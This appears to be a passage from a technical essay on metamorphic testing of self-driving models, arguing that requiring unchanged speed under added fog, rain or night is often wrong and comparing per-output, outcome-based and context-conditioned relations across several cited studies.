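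If a painted foggy frame looks exactly like a frame from real fog with 50 metres of visibility, a model that works from single frames must give the same speed for both. The test requires 25 metres per second for the painted frame, but the safe speed on a wet road in the real fog is at most 16.3 metres per second. A model that passes the test must therefore drive too fast in the real fog.

The right output for an image therefore depends on what probably caused it. At least three things can produce a washed-out picture of a road.

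| Cause | What is true of the road | A correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Real fog | Nobody can see far, and the surface may be damp | Slow down, leave more room, expect other drivers to notice the car late |
| Smeared lens | The air is clear and other drivers see normally | Slow down until the camera can see, clean the lens, rely on other sensors |
| Edited picture | The road is as it was on the day of the recording | None, because no car is moving |

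A car on the road should act on the first two possibilities, an obstruction in the air or on the glass, since nobody is editing its camera feed. In the test, only the tester knows that the cause was an edit. The two possibilities call for different actions in some respects, but a car that depends on this camera should slow down in both cases because its sight distance is short.

Sometimes a model can distinguish the causes. A smear stays in the same part of the frame while the scene moves past it, and a second camera probably won't have the same smear. Radar may show a clear road. A test that alters one frame from one camera removes most of these clues. If the tester leaves data from the model's other sensors unaltered, the model gets a foggy image along with, for example, lidar readings from a clear day. A good model might then reasonably discount the camera image and keep its speed, but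 this is little evidence of how it would drive in fog that affects both the camera and the lidar.

The objection holds when the rain is crudely painted. White lines drawn over a sunny road, with sharp shadows and a dry surface, don't look like rain, and a model that ignores them may be right. The test is then fair, but it measures whether the model can ignore white lines. Zhang and colleagues made the weather in *DeepRoad* more realistic so that failures would be more convincing. In a speed test, more realism also makes it less reasonable to expect the same output, because the image contains better evidence that the road is wet. Steering tests mostly avoid this problem, since the lane has the same shape in rain as in sun.

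A confidence score should reflect how much the image shows, whether or not the road itself has changed. Painted fog hides a distant pedestrian just as well as real fog does, so confidence that the pedestrian is there should fall in either case.

### Rain in a simulator

Testers could avoid the ambiguity by changing the scene in a simulator, but simulated rain may not make the road slippery. CARLA is a free driving simulator that researchers use to test complete driving systems in situations too dangerous to stage. According to *1st. World and client*, from the documentation for CARLA 0.9.9, weather changes "do not affect physics" and are only visuals for the cameras, so changing the weather settings to heavy rain does not reduce the tyres' grip.

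A car travelling at 25 metres per second would stop in about 70 metres in the simulated rain but would need about 105 metres on a real wet road. If an obstacle appeared 80 metres ahead, the car would stop in time in the simulator but hit the obstacle in reality. So even a test that counts collisions, and doesn't require equal outputs, can pass a model that ignores the rain.

Users can change the grip themselves. CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics* shows how to set the friction of each wheel, although the values return to their defaults when the run ends. For *VTrackIt* (2022), a dataset of simulated driving in CARLA, researchers varied the weather at random and adjusted the road friction for wet scenes. *EViDS* (2026) describes adding special road surfaces to CARLA and passing the friction under each tyre to CarSim, a separate program that calculates how the vehicle moves. The road surface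 in the camera image and the tyres' grip then come from the same simulated road.

Few driving simulators seem to link grip to weather automatically. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, compared their simulator with nine others, including CARLA, and reported that only theirs sets friction based on rainfall and surface type. Anyone testing in CARLA's newer version 1.0 should check whether its rain affects grip before drawing conclusions about wet roads.

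*SceneFactory* also gives some direct evidence for premise 3. The study trained driving policies and gave some of them the road surface type and water depth. On wet roads, the informed policies drove more safely than the others and reached their destinations as often. The peak deceleration needed to avoid a crash averaged 27.8 metres per second squared for the informed policies, compared with 58.7 for the others. Both figures are far beyond what an ordinary car's brakes can achieve, so even the informed policies still got into situations where braking could not have prevented a crash. The conditions were also extreme, with a friction coefficient of about 0.001 in the "hard rain" setting, which leaves the tyres almost no grip. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that drivers should respond to the state of the road, but poor evidence of how much they should slow down in ordinary rain.

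### Which changes a model should ignore

Invariance is still a good requirement for many changes. A nuisance factor affects the input without affecting the right output. Let s be the state of the road, air, light and traffic, and let n be everything else that affects the image, such as electronic noise in the camera. The image is x = h(s, n), and the right action is y = g(s). If a transformation changes only n, the right action stays the same.

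This reasoning assumes that the model can still infer s from the image. Slight noise leaves the road visible. A thick smear on the lens is also part of n, but it hides s, and a driver who can no longer see the road shouldn't continue as before. A nuisance factor can therefore change the correct driving when it is severe enough to hide s.

Whether a condition is a nuisance also depends on the output. Damp tarmac hardly affects the lane's direction, so it is close to a nuisance for steering, but it does affect the car's stopping distance.

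Tests of face recognition raise the same question. In *Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and colleagues edited photographs of faces in 13 ways and required face-recognition systems to rate each edited face as at least 80 per cent similar to the original. Hair color clearly shouldn't affect the result, because people dye their hair. But other edits made a person look younger or changed a woman's face into a man's, and it is debatable whether a system should still report the same person after that. The researchers note that adding glasses makes no sense as a test for automated passport control, where people have to take their glasses off.

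### Research on excessive invariance

Machine-learning researchers met a similar problem while studying image classifiers. For several years, most work on unreliable classifiers concerned excessive sensitivity, in which a change too small for a person to notice changes a network's output. Testing for invariance is a natural response to that fault.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that networks also ignore changes that matter. They built a classifier that could run backwards, reconstructing an image from the network's internal description of it. They then combined the part of one picture's description that determined the class with the rest of another's, and generated a new picture from the combination. To a person, the new picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it the same class scores as the first.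 They partly blamed the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class but doesn't reward it for using the rest of the evidence.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then showed that reducing one fault can worsen the other. They slightly altered images of handwritten digits so that people read a different digit while the network kept its old answer. Networks trained to resist small changes were more prone to this mistake. Some of these networks came with a correct mathematical proof that no change below a certain size could alter the output, but some changes below that size altered the digit people saw.

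A proof of that kind guarantees that a model satisfies an invariance relation, but the relation was false for some of the images it covered. The same problem arises with speed in fog, because a model proved to keep the same speed in any fog would be provably unsafe in thick fog.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) later studied what else networks ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they generated images and sounds that a network processes in nearly the same way as natural ones, but that people often couldn't recognise. The driving language models that answered equally well with a black image have a cruder form of the same fault.

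The comparison with driving has limits. The digit experiments used small changes to simple pictures, and it was easy to ask people which digit they saw. Painted fog alters most of the pixels, and people agree much less on the right speed. In both cases, though, a test for unwanted sensitivity can reward unwanted invariance unless the tester has checked that the right answer stayed the same.

### How far the argument reaches

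The argument is strong for speed and following distance when the source case is near the limit of what is safe and the change looks realistic. In such cases, invariance is still the wrong requirement even if the tolerance is widened or the rain is only painted onto the image. The argument doesn't apply to a car crawling in a queue, which may correctly keep the same speed in any weather. It is at least as strong for the model's confidence, since it applies there even when only the picture changes.

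It is much weaker for steering along a fixed path. Slowing down does change the steering angle a little, because tyres slip sideways more at higher speeds. A common approximation adds a term for this to the earlier formula L/R:

δ = L/R + K·v²/R,

where v is the speed and K describes how much extra steering the car needs as cornering gets harder. For an ordinary car, K might be about 2 degrees for each g of sideways acceleration. With 2.7 metres between the axles (L) and a bend of radius 300 metres (R), the angle is 0.94 degrees at 25 metres per second and 0.78 at 19.9. A correct driver who slows down for the rain therefore steers differently by about 0.16 degrees.

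Strictly, this breaks a relation that requires exact equality. But Ao and Pan allowed a change of 5 degrees, and *DeepTest* allowed Rambo 12.5 degrees of error, so a correction this small would rarely cause a false alarm. A tolerance does repair the relation here, because the correct steering angle changes by much less than the tolerance. *DeepTest* found a low rate of false alarms in a manual check of its results, which is consistent with this.

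The repair works only when the path should stay the same. A good driver may steer around rainwater that has flooded one side of the lane, or move over to leave more room when a van blocks the view of the pavement. A model that kept to the same path in those scenes could pass even a steering test that allowed no deviation.

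## Requiring invariance of some outputs only

Rain rarely changes the right steering angle along a fixed path by more than a fraction of a degree, but it often changes the right speed. A tester could therefore keep the invariance relation for steering and write a different relation for speed. To do this, the tester has to decide which outputs should stay the same under a given change to the scene.

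### A requirement with an entry for each output

In 2020, Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed a format for such requirements in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. Each requirement specifies a precisely defined transformation of the input, the range of strengths over which it applies, and whether each output must stay the same or change in step with the input.

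Their example is an object detector that gives each object a class and a box with a position and a size. If a tester moves an object within the image, the box must move by a corresponding amount, while its size and the object's class stay the same. The detector must also still find the same objects. But slight noise should leave every output unchanged.

Hu and colleagues require a perception module to cope with any image change that would not alter what a person perceives. For one street photograph, they used an automatic measure of image quality to set the limit of invisible noise at a variance of 0.067. When they added noise with a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the clean photograph. Both changes in output violate the requirement, though the second may point to a fault in the original output.

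The measured limit looks too high. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 shifts a typical pixel by about a quarter of the range, which anybody would notice. The noise in the YOLO test shifts a typical pixel by about 3 per cent, so the YOLO result doesn't depend on the limit.

A range based on human sight solves one problem with weather tests, because the requirement stops applying once fog is thick enough to hide a pedestrian from a person. But the same range doesn't work for driving decisions, because a person who can still recognise every pedestrian in the rain may slow down anyway if the road is slippery. Speed also needs a directional entry, such as "may fall but must not rise", which the format lacks.

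### Rain, night and a blocked view

The table below extends the format to six outputs of a driving system. It assumes that the rain, darkness or obstruction is in the scene or appears to be, and that the route and traffic are otherwise the same. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes adjusting a car's safety limits to its surroundings. Like the stopping rule, it starts from two effects of bad weather, a shorter view and less grip. It puts the loss of grip on snow-covered asphalt at half or more.

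| Output | Rain | Night | Parked van hiding part of the roadside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | Same, because a lorry is still a lorry, as long as the sensors can make it out | Same for anything lit; an unlit object beyond the headlights may disappear | Same for objects in view; nobody can classify a fully hidden one |
| Object position | Same within a tolerance, because drops on the lens blur edges but don't move objects | Same, with a wider tolerance, because distances are harder to judge in the dark | Same for objects in view; the box round a half-hidden one may shrink to the visible part |
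| Confidence | Usually moves towards the prior, because the image is weaker evidence | Falls for dark objects; may rise for lit ones, such as traffic lights | Falls for half-hidden objects; same for those in plain view |
| Steering | Nearly the same, because the bend has the same shape, unless the car avoids standing water | Nearly the same, for the same reason | Changes if the car moves over to leave more room; otherwise the same |
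| Speed | Falls if the car could no longer stop within the road it can see; otherwise may stay the same | Falls if the car can't stop within its headlights' range; may stay the same on a lit street | Falls if someone could step out into the car's path; same if the van is far from the road |
| Gap to the car in front | Grows if it was near the minimum, because braking takes longer, unless traffic slows | Often the same, because grip is unchanged and tail lights are easy to see | Same, because a van at the roadside doesn't affect how the car in front brakes |

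Invariance holds in all three conditions only in the class and position rows, and only for objects the sensors can still detect. Many of the other entries contain an "if" or an "unless", so specifying which output a requirement applies to does not determine what a correct driver does in a particular scene. It does remove the worst false requirements.

### How much the steering angle should change

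Among driving outputs, invariance looks safest for steering, because slowing down on a bend barely changes the angle of the front wheels. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles (L) on a bend of radius 200 metres (R), with K equal to 0.002 radians per metre per second squared, the earlier formula, L/R + K·v²/R, gives an angle of 1.16 degrees at 25 metres per second and 1.03 degrees at 20.

Leaving the path can have a much larger effect. Suppose the car moves 1 metre sideways in a smooth S-shape to avoid a puddle or leave more room beside a van. The tightest part of that curve determines the largest extra steering angle.

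| Manoeuvre | Largest change in steering |
|---|---|
| Slow from 25 to 20 m/s on the bend, same path | 0.13° |
| Move over 1 m in a distance of 40 m at 20 m/s, round a puddle | 0.64° each way |
| Move over 1 m in a distance of 15 m at 6.5 m/s, past a van | 3.6° each way |

With a tolerance of 1 degree, the first two would pass and the third would be flagged, although moving over for the van may be the best driving of the three. With Ao and Pan's tolerance of 5 degrees, all three would pass. A steering error of 2 degrees held for one second moves this car about 1.9 metres sideways at 20 metres per second, enough to leave its lane, but only about 0.26 metres at 6.5 metres per second. A fixed tolerance in degrees is therefore too loose at high speed or too strict at low speed, and often both.

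Testers can avoid part of this problem by measuring the car's path instead of its steering angle. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) did this with a real car in tests with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare, wet roads and heavy cloud. For runs that finished successfully, the researchers recorded how far the car strayed from its intended path and how much the steering jittered. Distance from the path, in metres, has the same meaning at any speed. This measure would still penalise a car that moved over for a puddle, unless the intended path already went around it.

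### Seven rules for steering and speed

Deng and colleagues built RMT, a tool that lets testers write a relation as an English sentence. The "if" part specifies what to change in the image, and the "then" part specifies what the car should do. The tool determines which edit to make and which comparison to run. With it, they could require unchanged steering in some tests and lower speed in others, whereas *DeepTest* and *DeepRoad* had required only equality.

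Deng and colleagues tested three network designs, Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101, each trained once to output a steering angle and once to output a speed. The three steering networks had similar average errors on ordinary images, from 2.65 to 2.73 degrees. They tested each rule on the road images that suited its edit, from 335 images for the fourth rule to the full test set of 942 for the seventh. For the fifth and sixth rules, "the same" meant within 1.39 degrees. They got this figure by scaling down the 10 degrees used in *DeepRoad*, which they took to be an angle of the steering wheel rather than the road wheels.

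The table gives the share of image pairs that broke each rule. The last row is a separate comparison that repeats the older weather rule with a newer image generator.

| Change to the image | Required response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| 2. Speed limit sign at the roadside | Slow down | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
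| 3. Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down by at least 30% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| 4. Pedestrian at the roadside, then closer | Slow down, then slow down more | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
| 5. Lane lines removed | Same steering | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| 6. Buildings replaced with trees | Same steering | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| 7. Day turned to night | Slow down | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Rain added | Same steering | 2.1% | 58.0% | 0.2% |

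(Another table in the paper gives 86.5 per cent for VGG16 under the first rule. The lower figure matches the paper's count of 46 violations in 532 pairs and its statement that VGG16 did best on that rule.)

VGG16's steering changes are probably real faults. Its steering angle changed by more than 1.39 degrees in over half of the rainy images, about ten times the change that slowing from 25 to 20 metres per second would explain. The angle also changed this much when trees replaced buildings, which shouldn't matter to a lane-keeping network. The image editing may have caused some of these changes, since human raters found the pictures with trees the least realistic.

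The speed results need more care, because even a tiny reduction meets a requirement to slow down. VGG16 and ResNet101 mostly passed under the first rule, but when Deng and colleagues required a drop of at least 10 per cent, both failed in about 89 per cent of pairs. Most of the passes were therefore reductions of less than 10 per cent, which might do little to protect a pedestrian. ResNet101 responded much more strongly to darkness, cutting its speed by at least 30 per cent in 38 per cent of the night images and by at least half in 21 per cent.

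The directional rules can also be false. A car needs to slow down for a speed limit sign only if it is going faster than the limit. The night rule applied to every image regardless of the car's speed or the street lighting, so some violations of it may be correct driving.

### Networks that never change their output

Of the three designs, Epoch had the worst results where the output was supposed to change and close to the best where it was supposed to stay the same. A network that gave the same output for every image would be a more extreme case, passing every invariance test and failing every test that required the speed to fall.

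Testing steering by invariance alone has a serious weakness. Epoch and ResNet101 look almost equally good on the fifth and sixth rules and the rain rule. These tests can't distinguish a network that recognises the lane despite the rain from one that barely uses the image. Average error may not distinguish them either, because most recorded driving is nearly straight, and the output of a network that always steers by a small angle will usually be close to the human driver's.

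Deng and colleagues suggest that Epoch predicts conservatively because of its simple design. That may explain its steering, but it doesn't fully explain the speed results. Epoch's steering and speed outputs came from two separately trained networks, so a tester can infer little about speed from steady steering. If the predicted speed had only varied at random, it would have fallen in about half of the pairs. It failed to fall in 93 per cent of the night images, so it probably rose a little in most of them. The speed network seems to have responded to darkness in the wrong direction.

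To catch a constant output, a tester has to include cases where the output must change. For steering, the tester can use recorded bends of different sharpness and require the steering to differ between them by roughly the amount the geometry implies. This is more reliable than mirroring the image, because a network that always steers straight ahead passes the mirroring test. For speed, the tester can add a stopped car directly ahead, where almost any correct driver would have to brake.

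### What human raters thought

A violation shows only that a network broke the rule, so Deng and colleagues asked people whether the flagged behaviour was wrong. They recruited 64 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded the three with less than a year of driving experience. The workers saw 345 pairs of original and altered images with VGG16's outputs for both, but didn't know which pairs had broken a rule. For each pair, they rated from 1 to 7 how real the altered image looked and how reasonable the new output was.

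The images scored fairly well on realism, averaging about 6 for added pedestrians and signs, above 5 for night and for missing lane lines, and about 4.7 for buildings turned into trees.

The ratings of the outputs don't clearly support the rules. If a rule identifies bad driving, raters should give the outputs it flags low marks. For most rules, though, the flagged outputs had a median of 6 out of 7, so people found them reasonable. Deng and colleagues point out that these samples contained few violations, about one pair in twenty for the pedestrian rules. But violations made up 35 per cent of the night rule's sample, and the flagged outputs still averaged 5, above the neutral rating of 4. For the rule about trees, the average was 4.

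The paper nevertheless concludes that raters saw the violations as likely errors. As evidence, it states that the average rating was lower for pairs that obeyed the rules than for pairs that broke them. Since 7 on the scale means "pretty reasonable", this would mean that raters found the violations more reasonable. The statement may be a misprint, but the medians for the separate rules don't support the conclusion either.

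The raters may also be poor judges of this question. They saw still images and a pair of numbers, without the traffic behind or the seconds before. Their average agreement on whether outputs were reasonable was 0.37, where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before relying on such ratings. The results suggest that the edited images were believable but leave open whether the flagged outputs were faults. For the night rule, the raters' tolerance is consistent with the stopping calculations, in which a car can often keep its speed after dark.

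### Whole drives in a simulator

RMT tests models on single images. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) applied the same division of outputs to complete drives in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*. Their program, CoCoMEGA, searches for pairs of simulated drives that break a relation as badly as possible. They tested Interfuser, a driving system that combines camera and lidar data and then ranked among the best on CARLA's public leaderboard.

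The relations fall into two groups. In the first, speed had to fall by at least 20 per cent when a pedestrian appeared at the roadside or ahead, when a vehicle appeared ahead, when day became night, or when sunshine became rain. In the second, steering could change by at most 1 degree when fog density changed or when the weather changed between sunny and rainy.

Comparing two drives is harder than comparing two images, because a car that stops for a pedestrian reaches every later point at a different time. The program first matches the moments of the two drives. It then compares speeds only where the car should be reacting, such as when the pedestrian is near. For changes in weather, it compares speeds throughout the drive. If the car did 10 metres per second in the original drive, it should do at most 8 in the altered one, so a car that slows only to 9 has a violation of 1 metre per second.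 The program averages the violations over the drive.

In each of ten searches of about 200 simulations, CoCoMEGA found violations with a severity of at least 0.3 for all five speed relations. It found violations with a severity of at least 1.5 for an average of 56 per cent of these relations. A single test could combine several changes, such as rain and a pedestrian, so these figures don't show how Interfuser responds to rain alone. Neither CoCoMEGA nor the two simpler search methods found any violations for steering.

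Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that Interfuser may be particularly good at handling changes in weather. That is possible, but a system that ignored the weather would also steer the same in rain as in sunshine and break the speed relation for rain. The steering result is good evidence of stable lane-keeping, but it doesn't show whether Interfuser recognised the rain. An engineer who ran only the steering tests would have found nothing wrong.

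The required drop of 20 per cent is also somewhat arbitrary. It is very close to what the stopping rule requires of a car that was driving at its dry-road limit, but far too large for a car in a slow queue.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues (2025) built CoCoMagic, a successor to this program, to compare the released version of the Interfuser driving system with a copy they had retrained on additional simulated driving. In the first of one pair of drives, the car crossed an empty junction in clear weather. For the second, CoCoMagic added rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The original version slowed down and stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, with a violation of 1.14.

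Here the speed relation found a convincing fault. The steering relations in the same study are less sound. One requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when its own speed changes. If the driver takes 2 seconds to move over by 1 metre, a car at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres and its steering peaks at about 2.1 degrees. At 20 metres per second it covers 40 metres and the steering peaks at 0.64 degrees. A correct driver would turn the wheels less than a third as far at the higher speed, so the relation is a false invariance requirement even though it concerns only steering.

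### Do recent models slow down in bad weather?

Before writing a test that requires driving models to slow down in rain or darkness, it would help to know whether current models already do. Several studies from 2026 are related to this question, but they mostly measure other things.

In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) ran two leading systems on 100 difficult simulated routes, with roadworks, people running into the road and pedestrians hidden by vehicles or buildings. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo uses only cameras. Each had a collision on more than 40 per cent of the routes.

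On one stormy night route, a child runs across the road. SimLingo approached much faster than LEAD and hit the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child came into view. At that speed a car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds but needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, even with a reaction time of half a second. Braking at that point could not have prevented the collision, so the main fault was the approach speed. With LEAD, the child was in view for 1.2 seconds before the collision. LEAD braked, accelerated again and hit the child at 20.7 km/h.

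The *Safe2Drive* results by weather don't show whether either system generally slows down. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 48 per cent of the stormy night routes and 18 per cent of the clear daytime ones. LEAD got stuck most often in foggy dusk, on 39 per cent of routes compared with 32 per cent in clear daytime, which Sahu and colleagues interpret as hesitation. But *Safe2Drive* divided its 100 routes between the three kinds of weather, so the figures for each come from different routes. The paper gives no average speeds.

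*Hidden Hazards* (2026) measured how far planners planned to travel, which is closer to speed. It used real recordings, including 1,040 night scenes and 186 rain scenes with something dangerous in the car's path, and covered the part of the camera image that showed the hazard. In the night scenes, covering the hazard made the planner AutoVLA plan to travel 2.75 metres further and raised its collision rate by 4.4 percentage points. Another planner, Qwen-Drive, planned to travel 0.51 metres less, but its collision rate rose by 9.0 points.

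A relation requiring the car not to go further when its view gets worse would flag AutoVLA here and, on average, pass Qwen-Drive. But Qwen-Drive's collision rate rose twice as much as AutoVLA's, so planning to travel half a metre less was evidently not enough. The comparison is between a visible and a hidden hazard, both at night, so it doesn't show whether either planner drives more slowly at night than by day.

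Other benchmarks report scores that combine safety with progress along the route, so a planner that sensibly slowed down in fog could lose points for it. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), which uses such a score, simulated weather and lighting lowered AutoVLA's score by 19 points on average, mostly in fog and snow, while some other planners lost only 2 or 3. Some of a loss that large probably reflects worse driving, but the total alone doesn't show how much.

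Results are mixed for language models that answer questions about driving. Gangisetty and colleagues show one scene in clear, foggy, rainy and snowy versions. PaliGemma changed its answer with the weather, and Moondream did not. All of their models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, apparently because "yes" is usually the right answer at night to questions such as whether to reduce speed. Answering that a car should slow down is also very different from braking.

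None of these studies makes the simplest comparison, between a current model's speed on the same road with and without rain, although testers have the tools to do it. For example, the system built by Liang and colleagues already has separate checks for slowing down and for keeping the current speed and steering.

### Comparing how the drive ends

A tester can also compare the results of actions instead of the actions themselves. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022) develops this idea for programs that learn to act by trial and error, and tries it on three simple games. A relaxation is an easier version of a situation. If the program succeeds in the harder version but fails in the easier one, the failure must have been avoidable, so the program has a fault.

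The reasoning is sound if "easier" means that whatever works in the harder situation also works in the easier one. A car that stops in time on a wet road could drive the same way on a dry one and stop sooner. If it crashes on the dry road, the change in conditions doesn't explain the crash, and the tester can conclude this without knowing the right speed for either road.

Suppose that an obstacle blocks the road 80 metres ahead. With the values used for the stopping rule, three drivers do as follows.

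| Driver | Wet road | Dry road | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows for rain | 19.9 m/s, stops in 70 m | 25 m/s, stops in 71 m | Passes |
| Reckless in the dry | 19.9 m/s, stops in 70 m | 30 m/s, needs 96 m, crashes | Flagged |
| Ignores rain | 25 m/s, needs 105 m, crashes | 25 m/s, stops in 71 m | Passes |

The first driver would fail a strict same-speed test but correctly passes this one. The relation allows a driver to slow down, drop back or steer round a puddle, as long as the drive ends safely, so it avoids most of the false alarms in the earlier tests.

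But it also passes the driver who ignores the rain, because it allows worse outcomes in harder situations. Counting collisions would catch that driver if the simulator makes wet roads slippery. The first driver's success on the same wet road shows that the crash was avoidable, which the count alone can't show. Running several models through each scene therefore makes the method much stronger.

Deciding which scene is easier takes some judgement. Removing rain restores grip and visibility, but in a realistic simulation it may also make the surrounding traffic go faster. Removing a van reveals what was behind it, which usually helps, but may also remove the driver's reason to slow down. The original argument still applies to the van, since the driver could have passed just as slowly without it.

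Chance is another difficulty. A car can speed past a hidden area many times without harm if nobody steps out, so the tester has to put a pedestrian there. Simulators can also give different results for the same test. In CoCoMagic, Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran every test with a violation above 0.2 two more times and used the median of the three results. A relation on outcomes needs similar repetition, because one unlucky run on the easy road would look like a fault.

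The largest drawback is computing time. RMT made and checked all 942 night images in about 131 seconds. CoCoMEGA needed about two minutes for each simulated test, so running 942 of them one after another would take about 31 hours. A tester also needs a complete driving system to run in the simulator, because a network that only converts an image into a steering angle has no outcome to compare until someone connects it to a car.

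Finally, if a test only checks whether the car hits the obstacle, a car that never moves will pass in both wet and dry conditions, just as a model with constant output passes every invariance test. The tester also has to measure progress, for instance by requiring the car to reach its destination, and decide how much extra time a careful driver may take in heavy rain.

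## Making a relation depend on the driving situation

Even after a tester chooses which outputs should stay the same, whether they should do so still depends on many conditions, such as whether the car could still stop within the stretch of road it can see. The tester can write such a condition into the relation, so that the test applies only in scenes where the relation is valid.

### A relation with a context condition

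DeVries and Fredericks, in *Triggering Adaptation via Contextual Metamorphic Relations* (2024), define a contextual metamorphic relation as

C ⟹ MR,

where C is the context condition and MR is an ordinary metamorphic relation. The program fails only if C is true and MR is broken. If C is false, it passes whatever it does.

Their example is a toy drone, a ball with a propeller on top and an infrared lamp and sensor underneath. If the sensor picks up reflected light, something is close below, so the drone adds thrust and climbs. If it picks up nothing, the drone reduces thrust and sinks. DeVries and Fredericks had seen such a drone fly away outdoors, perhaps because sunlight contains infrared too. They wrote one relation for each situation:

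- If the last reading showed reflected light, the light should now weaken or at least grow more slowly, because the drone should be moving away from whatever is below it.
- If the last reading showed no light, some should appear within a limited time, because the drone should be sinking towards the floor.

Either relation would flag a correctly working drone as faulty if a tester applied it at the wrong moment. With the conditions attached, exactly one of them applies at any time. If the light doesn't weaken while the drone is climbing, the drone stops climbing and sinks.

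Most relations already have a condition on their inputs, and C is part of that condition, so the form adds no new logic. *A Two-phase Metamorphic Approach for Testing Industrial Control Systems* (2022), for example, requires a relation to hold only for inputs that meet a stated constraint. Writing C separately mainly helps by making testers state when they think the relation holds.

The side of the arrow a requirement goes on affects which systems fail. In the position paper that limited relations to a system's operational design domain, Zhang and colleagues also limited the system's uncertainty, on the output side. A pair satisfies the relation only if the outputs match and the uncertainty for the altered image is below a threshold. A system that correctly reports high uncertainty in thick fog therefore fails. Moving the limit into C would fix this, but then a system that always reported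 high uncertainty could never fail. Conditions are safer when they depend on the scene and not on the outputs under test.

### A conditional rule for speed

"Slow down in rain" has two faults as a relation. It flags a car that was already slow enough, and it passes one that slows by a trivial amount. A conditional rule can fix both. Let v be the car's speed in the source case, v′ its speed in the follow-up case, and v_safe the highest speed that the stopping rule allows with the new grip and sight distance. Then:

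- if v > v_safe, the new speed must satisfy v′ ≤ v_safe;
- otherwise, it must satisfy v′ ≤ v.

The two lines together say that v′ ≤ min(v, v_safe).

The table compares this rule with two simpler ones. The same-speed rule allows a change of 2 metres per second either way. The friction coefficient is 0.4 on wet roads and 0.6 in the drizzle, and the reaction time is 1 second, as before.

| Scene after the change | v_safe | Speed before and after | Correct? | Same speed | Speed must fall | Conditional rule |
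|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free wet road, 70.5 m of view | 19.9 m/s | 25, then 25 | No | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Free wet road, 70.5 m of view | 19.9 m/s | 25, then 24.5 | No | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| Free wet road, 70.5 m of view | 19.9 m/s | 25, then 19.9 | Yes | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Queue in fog on a wet road, 50 m of view | 16.3 m/s | 5, then 5 | Yes | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
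| Stopped at a red light, wet road, 50 m of view | 16.3 m/s | 0, then 0 | Yes | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| Light drizzle, 200 m of view | 43 m/s | 25, then 25 | Yes | Passes | Flagged | Passes |

The stopped car shows the problem with direction most clearly, since it can't go any slower. The conditional rule gives the right verdict in every row, but partly because it uses information that a purely metamorphic test doesn't. Only the requirement v′ ≤ v compares the two runs. The requirement v′ ≤ v_safe concerns only the follow-up case, so a tester could check it without running the original scene.

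That comparison is also the less reliable half. A model that outputs 5 metres per second for a clear scene and 5.2 for a foggy one is not making an error, so the rule needs a small tolerance. Correct driving can also break the rule. A driver facing a low sun may correctly go slowly because of the glare, then speed up a little when rain clouds cover the sun. To avoid flagging this as an error, the tester could apply the comparison only when the change has not made anything easier to see.

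The rule covers only speed, which isn't enough in a queue. With the RSS formula and the braking values used earlier, a car following another at 5 metres per second needs a gap of 8.5 metres on a dry road and 11.0 on a wet one. If it keeps its speed and a 9-metre gap when the road is wet, it passes the speed rule but is too close. It should drop back by 2 metres, unless the whole queue slows to 4 metres per second. A tester needs a second rule for the gap, and has to check it several seconds into the drive, because widening a gap takes time.

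Adding a condition can also make some false invariance relations valid. A detector cannot be expected to find the same distant pedestrians in fog as in clear weather. But by the fog formula, a pedestrian at half the visibility distance keeps about 14 per cent of their contrast, which should often be enough for a good detector. The tester could require unchanged detections only up to that distance, or up to a shorter one if experiments show that 14 per cent is too little.

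### Relations taken from traffic rules

Writing such conditions by hand takes time. Liang and colleagues built *AutoMT*, which uses language models to write relations from traffic rules and choose scenes that suit them. The researchers took 38 rules from German rulebooks and 72 from Californian ones.

Three language models each turn a traffic rule into a candidate relation with three parts. "Given" is the type of road, "When" is the change to the scene, and "Then" is the expected behaviour, which is to slow down, turn left, turn right or keep the current speed and steering. The models must choose each part from a prepared list that two driving experts helped to refine. The system scores each candidate on whether the traffic rule mentions all three parts, whether the relation fits the rule and whether the parts fit each other, then keeps the candidate with the best score.

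A vision-language model describes the time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects in a recorded drive. *AutoMT* adds the car's recorded speed and steering to this description and searches its collection for a relation that matches. If several match, it picks the one it has used least. Image and video generators then make the follow-up case.

Three specialists in metamorphic testing judged whether each relation agreed with its traffic rule. They endorsed 93.3 per cent of the German relations and 94.4 per cent of the Californian ones. Their agreement with each other was almost perfect for California but moderate for Germany. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to unfamiliar signs and ambiguous translation.

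One relation they rejected required a car on any road to slow down when the system added a 50 km/h limit sign. An expert objected that a car already below the limit has no reason to slow down. Another rejected relation required a car approaching an intersection to keep its current speed when a green light appeared, which would leave a stationary car waiting at a green light.

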